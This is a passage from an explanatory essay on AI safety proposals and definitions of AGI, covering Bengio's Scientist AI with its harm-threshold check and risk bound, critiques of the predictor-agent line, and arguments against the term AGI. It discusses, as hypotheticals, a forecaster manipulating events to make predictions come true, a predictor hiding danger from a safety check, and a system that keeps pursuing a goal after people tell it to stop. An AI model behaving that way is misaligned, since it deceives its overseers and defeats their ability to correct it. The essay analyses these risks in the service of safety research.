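Here $y$ is a statement, $x$ is the context and $D$ is the training data. $Q$ is the system's answer, and $P$ is the probability an ideal reasoner would reach by updating certain prior assumptions on the data. If most organisers underestimate their catering bills, and the data include enough actual bills, the system should predict a higher figure than organisers typically do.

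Under this method, developers also must not reward the system for anything that happens after people use its predictions. A forecaster rewarded for predicting a conference's attendance correctly could learn to announce that it will be empty, which would keep people away and make the forecast correct. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data, so it would gain nothing by influencing events.

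Before releasing an answer, separate software would ask the predictor how likely some serious harm is if the answer goes out, $p_1$, and if it doesn't, $p_0$. It would withhold the answer if

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold chosen in advance. If an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the left side is about 0.7, so the software would block it at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 1.

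This check is useless if the predictor itself hides the danger, so Bengio and colleagues proved a limit on the chance that training produces such a predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

They group all possible predictors by their score on the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C$ is the factor by which training could multiply that share. If, to invent some numbers, $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They expect $R$ to be tiny because a predictor could cause the harms they consider only by making many coordinated errors or very large ones. They expect $C$ to be small because training never rewards those errors for their effects. But nobody has measured $C$ for a real system. The theorem has to assume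 that $C$ isn't too large, and anyone who suspects that capable predictors tend to become secret planners will doubt that.

Some critics think the line between predictors and agents is too sharp. In a forum discussion of the 2025 paper *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, one commenter imagines an AI that only classifies chess moves by quality. It becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the move it rates highest, although nothing inside it has changed.

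A defender of the proposal replies that an agent chooses its outputs for their effects, so its answer depends on how people will respond, whereas an honest predictor's answer depends only on what is true. Suppose a conference organiser asks how likely the hall is to flood, and in one case adds that she will cancel if the figure is high. An honest predictor gives the same figure either way. A system trying to make the conference happen would have a reason to give a lower figure when she might cancel. This difference seems real, and researchers could test for it, at least with systems that can't tell when they are being tested. But a predictor's honesty offers no protection when the user asks which action would achieve a harmful goal, because an honest answer would give the user a plan for achieving it.

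*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises two more problems. The first is that the best answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent to do it. The second is that a system that never acts can't learn cause and effect from observations alone. This second objection is weaker than it looks, since the training data can include the results of medical trials and other experiments that people have already run. Still, an AI that could choose its own experiments might well learn faster, which would make Bengio's approach less competitive.

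Money is already an obstacle. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, had raised about $35 million by April, according to Wiblin, and training a model to compete with the leading ones would take billions. Bengio also accepts that people want agents. He now plans to build one from the honest predictor, by having it estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Scientist AI would then separate understanding from agency while the predictor is trained, but the finished product would combine them.

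### Judging by what is inside

Most of these proposals identify a dangerous system by what it can do or what it is trying to do. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, would define AGI by how it works inside. He thinks there is a correct algorithm for general intelligence, which people use, and that other systems may only approximate it, as a polynomial can approximate a curve. For example, $x - x^3/6$ is close to $\sin x$ when $x$ is small (both are about 0.479 at $x = 0.5$), but at $x = 10$ the polynomial gives about −157 and the sine is about −0.54.

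In the same way, an approximation of general intelligence might be very good at some tasks and very bad at others, need far more computing power, or fail to master new fields without help. Ruthenis doesn't think these limits would make it safe, and he accepts that a language model might be able to kill everyone without being an AGI.

One of his critics would count any software as AGI if it could cause human extinction even when people tried to stop it. Another commenter answered that a flight-control program steering a large asteroid into the Earth would meet this standard, though nobody would call it intelligent. The critic also doubts that there is a single correct algorithm, and expects many with different mixes of strengths.

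The asteroid program shows that "could cause extinction" is a poor definition of intelligence, but it may still be a good guide to what people should worry about. Ruthenis's distinction is more useful for forecasting. If language models work as human intelligence does, experience with people is some guide to what the models will do next, such as whether METR's time horizons will start to grow even faster, but that experience could mislead if the models only approximate human intelligence. Nobody can yet look inside a model and tell which kind it is, so a regulator deciding now would have to go by its behaviour.

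### Doing without the term

Some people would rather stop talking about AGI. In *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, the policy researcher Helen Toner compares the concept to a cloud. It was useful for pointing in a direction from far away, but now that AI is close to it or inside it, people can't agree on where it begins. Irving replied that a useful distant target looks vague from close by. On that view, the vagueness is a sign of progress and doesn't mean the target was a bad one. But people still lack a threshold when they most want one.

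Replacing the word may only postpone the problem. A forum post with the same title as Toner's essay, which it discusses, quotes her suggestion of "superintelligence" for something still far off. The post's author already doubts that superintelligence is far off in every field. In correspondence published by the blogger Milan, Andrew Conner imagines people in the 19th century waiting for an "artificial general machine". Machines soon dug holes far better than people, but they still struggle to sew clothes, so there was never a day when they overtook people at physical work.

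AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* concludes that a company's announcement of AGI would give nobody a reason to act, on safety or anything else. Microsoft's old contract with OpenAI was an exception, but only because the two companies had agreed to attach consequences to the term.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case against the term, focusing on its use as a goal. It describes six "traps" that the term makes worse. The term suggests an agreement that doesn't exist, encourages vague experiments, hides value judgements behind technical language, and lets money or luck determine the field's aims. It also lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for, and shuts out people and disciplines that should have a say. On the last point, the paper cites Melanie Mitchell, among others, who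 complains that claims about AGI ignore long-running debates in psychology and cognitive science about what intelligence is. The paper recommends many specific goals, set by a wider range of people.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that careful definitions, such as DeepMind's levels, avoid some of the traps, but think the term would keep its cultural baggage. Their argument has less force when AGI is something to guard against, because a field that doesn't need a single goal can still need a name for a hazard.

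The usual alternative is to name specific dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues, who scored GPT-5 on ten mental abilities, list several separately from AGI. A "pandemic AI" could create new, deadly pathogens, a "cyberwarfare AI" could carry out complex attacks on vital infrastructure, and a "recursive AI" could develop much better AI without human help. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments choose observable events that would make them revise their plans, such as AI completing software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research.

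These terms suit misuse especially well, because an evaluator can test whether a model helps with pathogens without first deciding whether it is general or has goals. But a list covers only the dangers someone thought to include. A system that meets Carlsmith's conditions could look for an unlisted route to its objective and change course when people blocked it. Someone deciding whether to release a model therefore needs the list, but also needs to know whether the model keeps pursuing an outcome after people tell it to stop, when it runs in the scaffolds they are likely to build for it.
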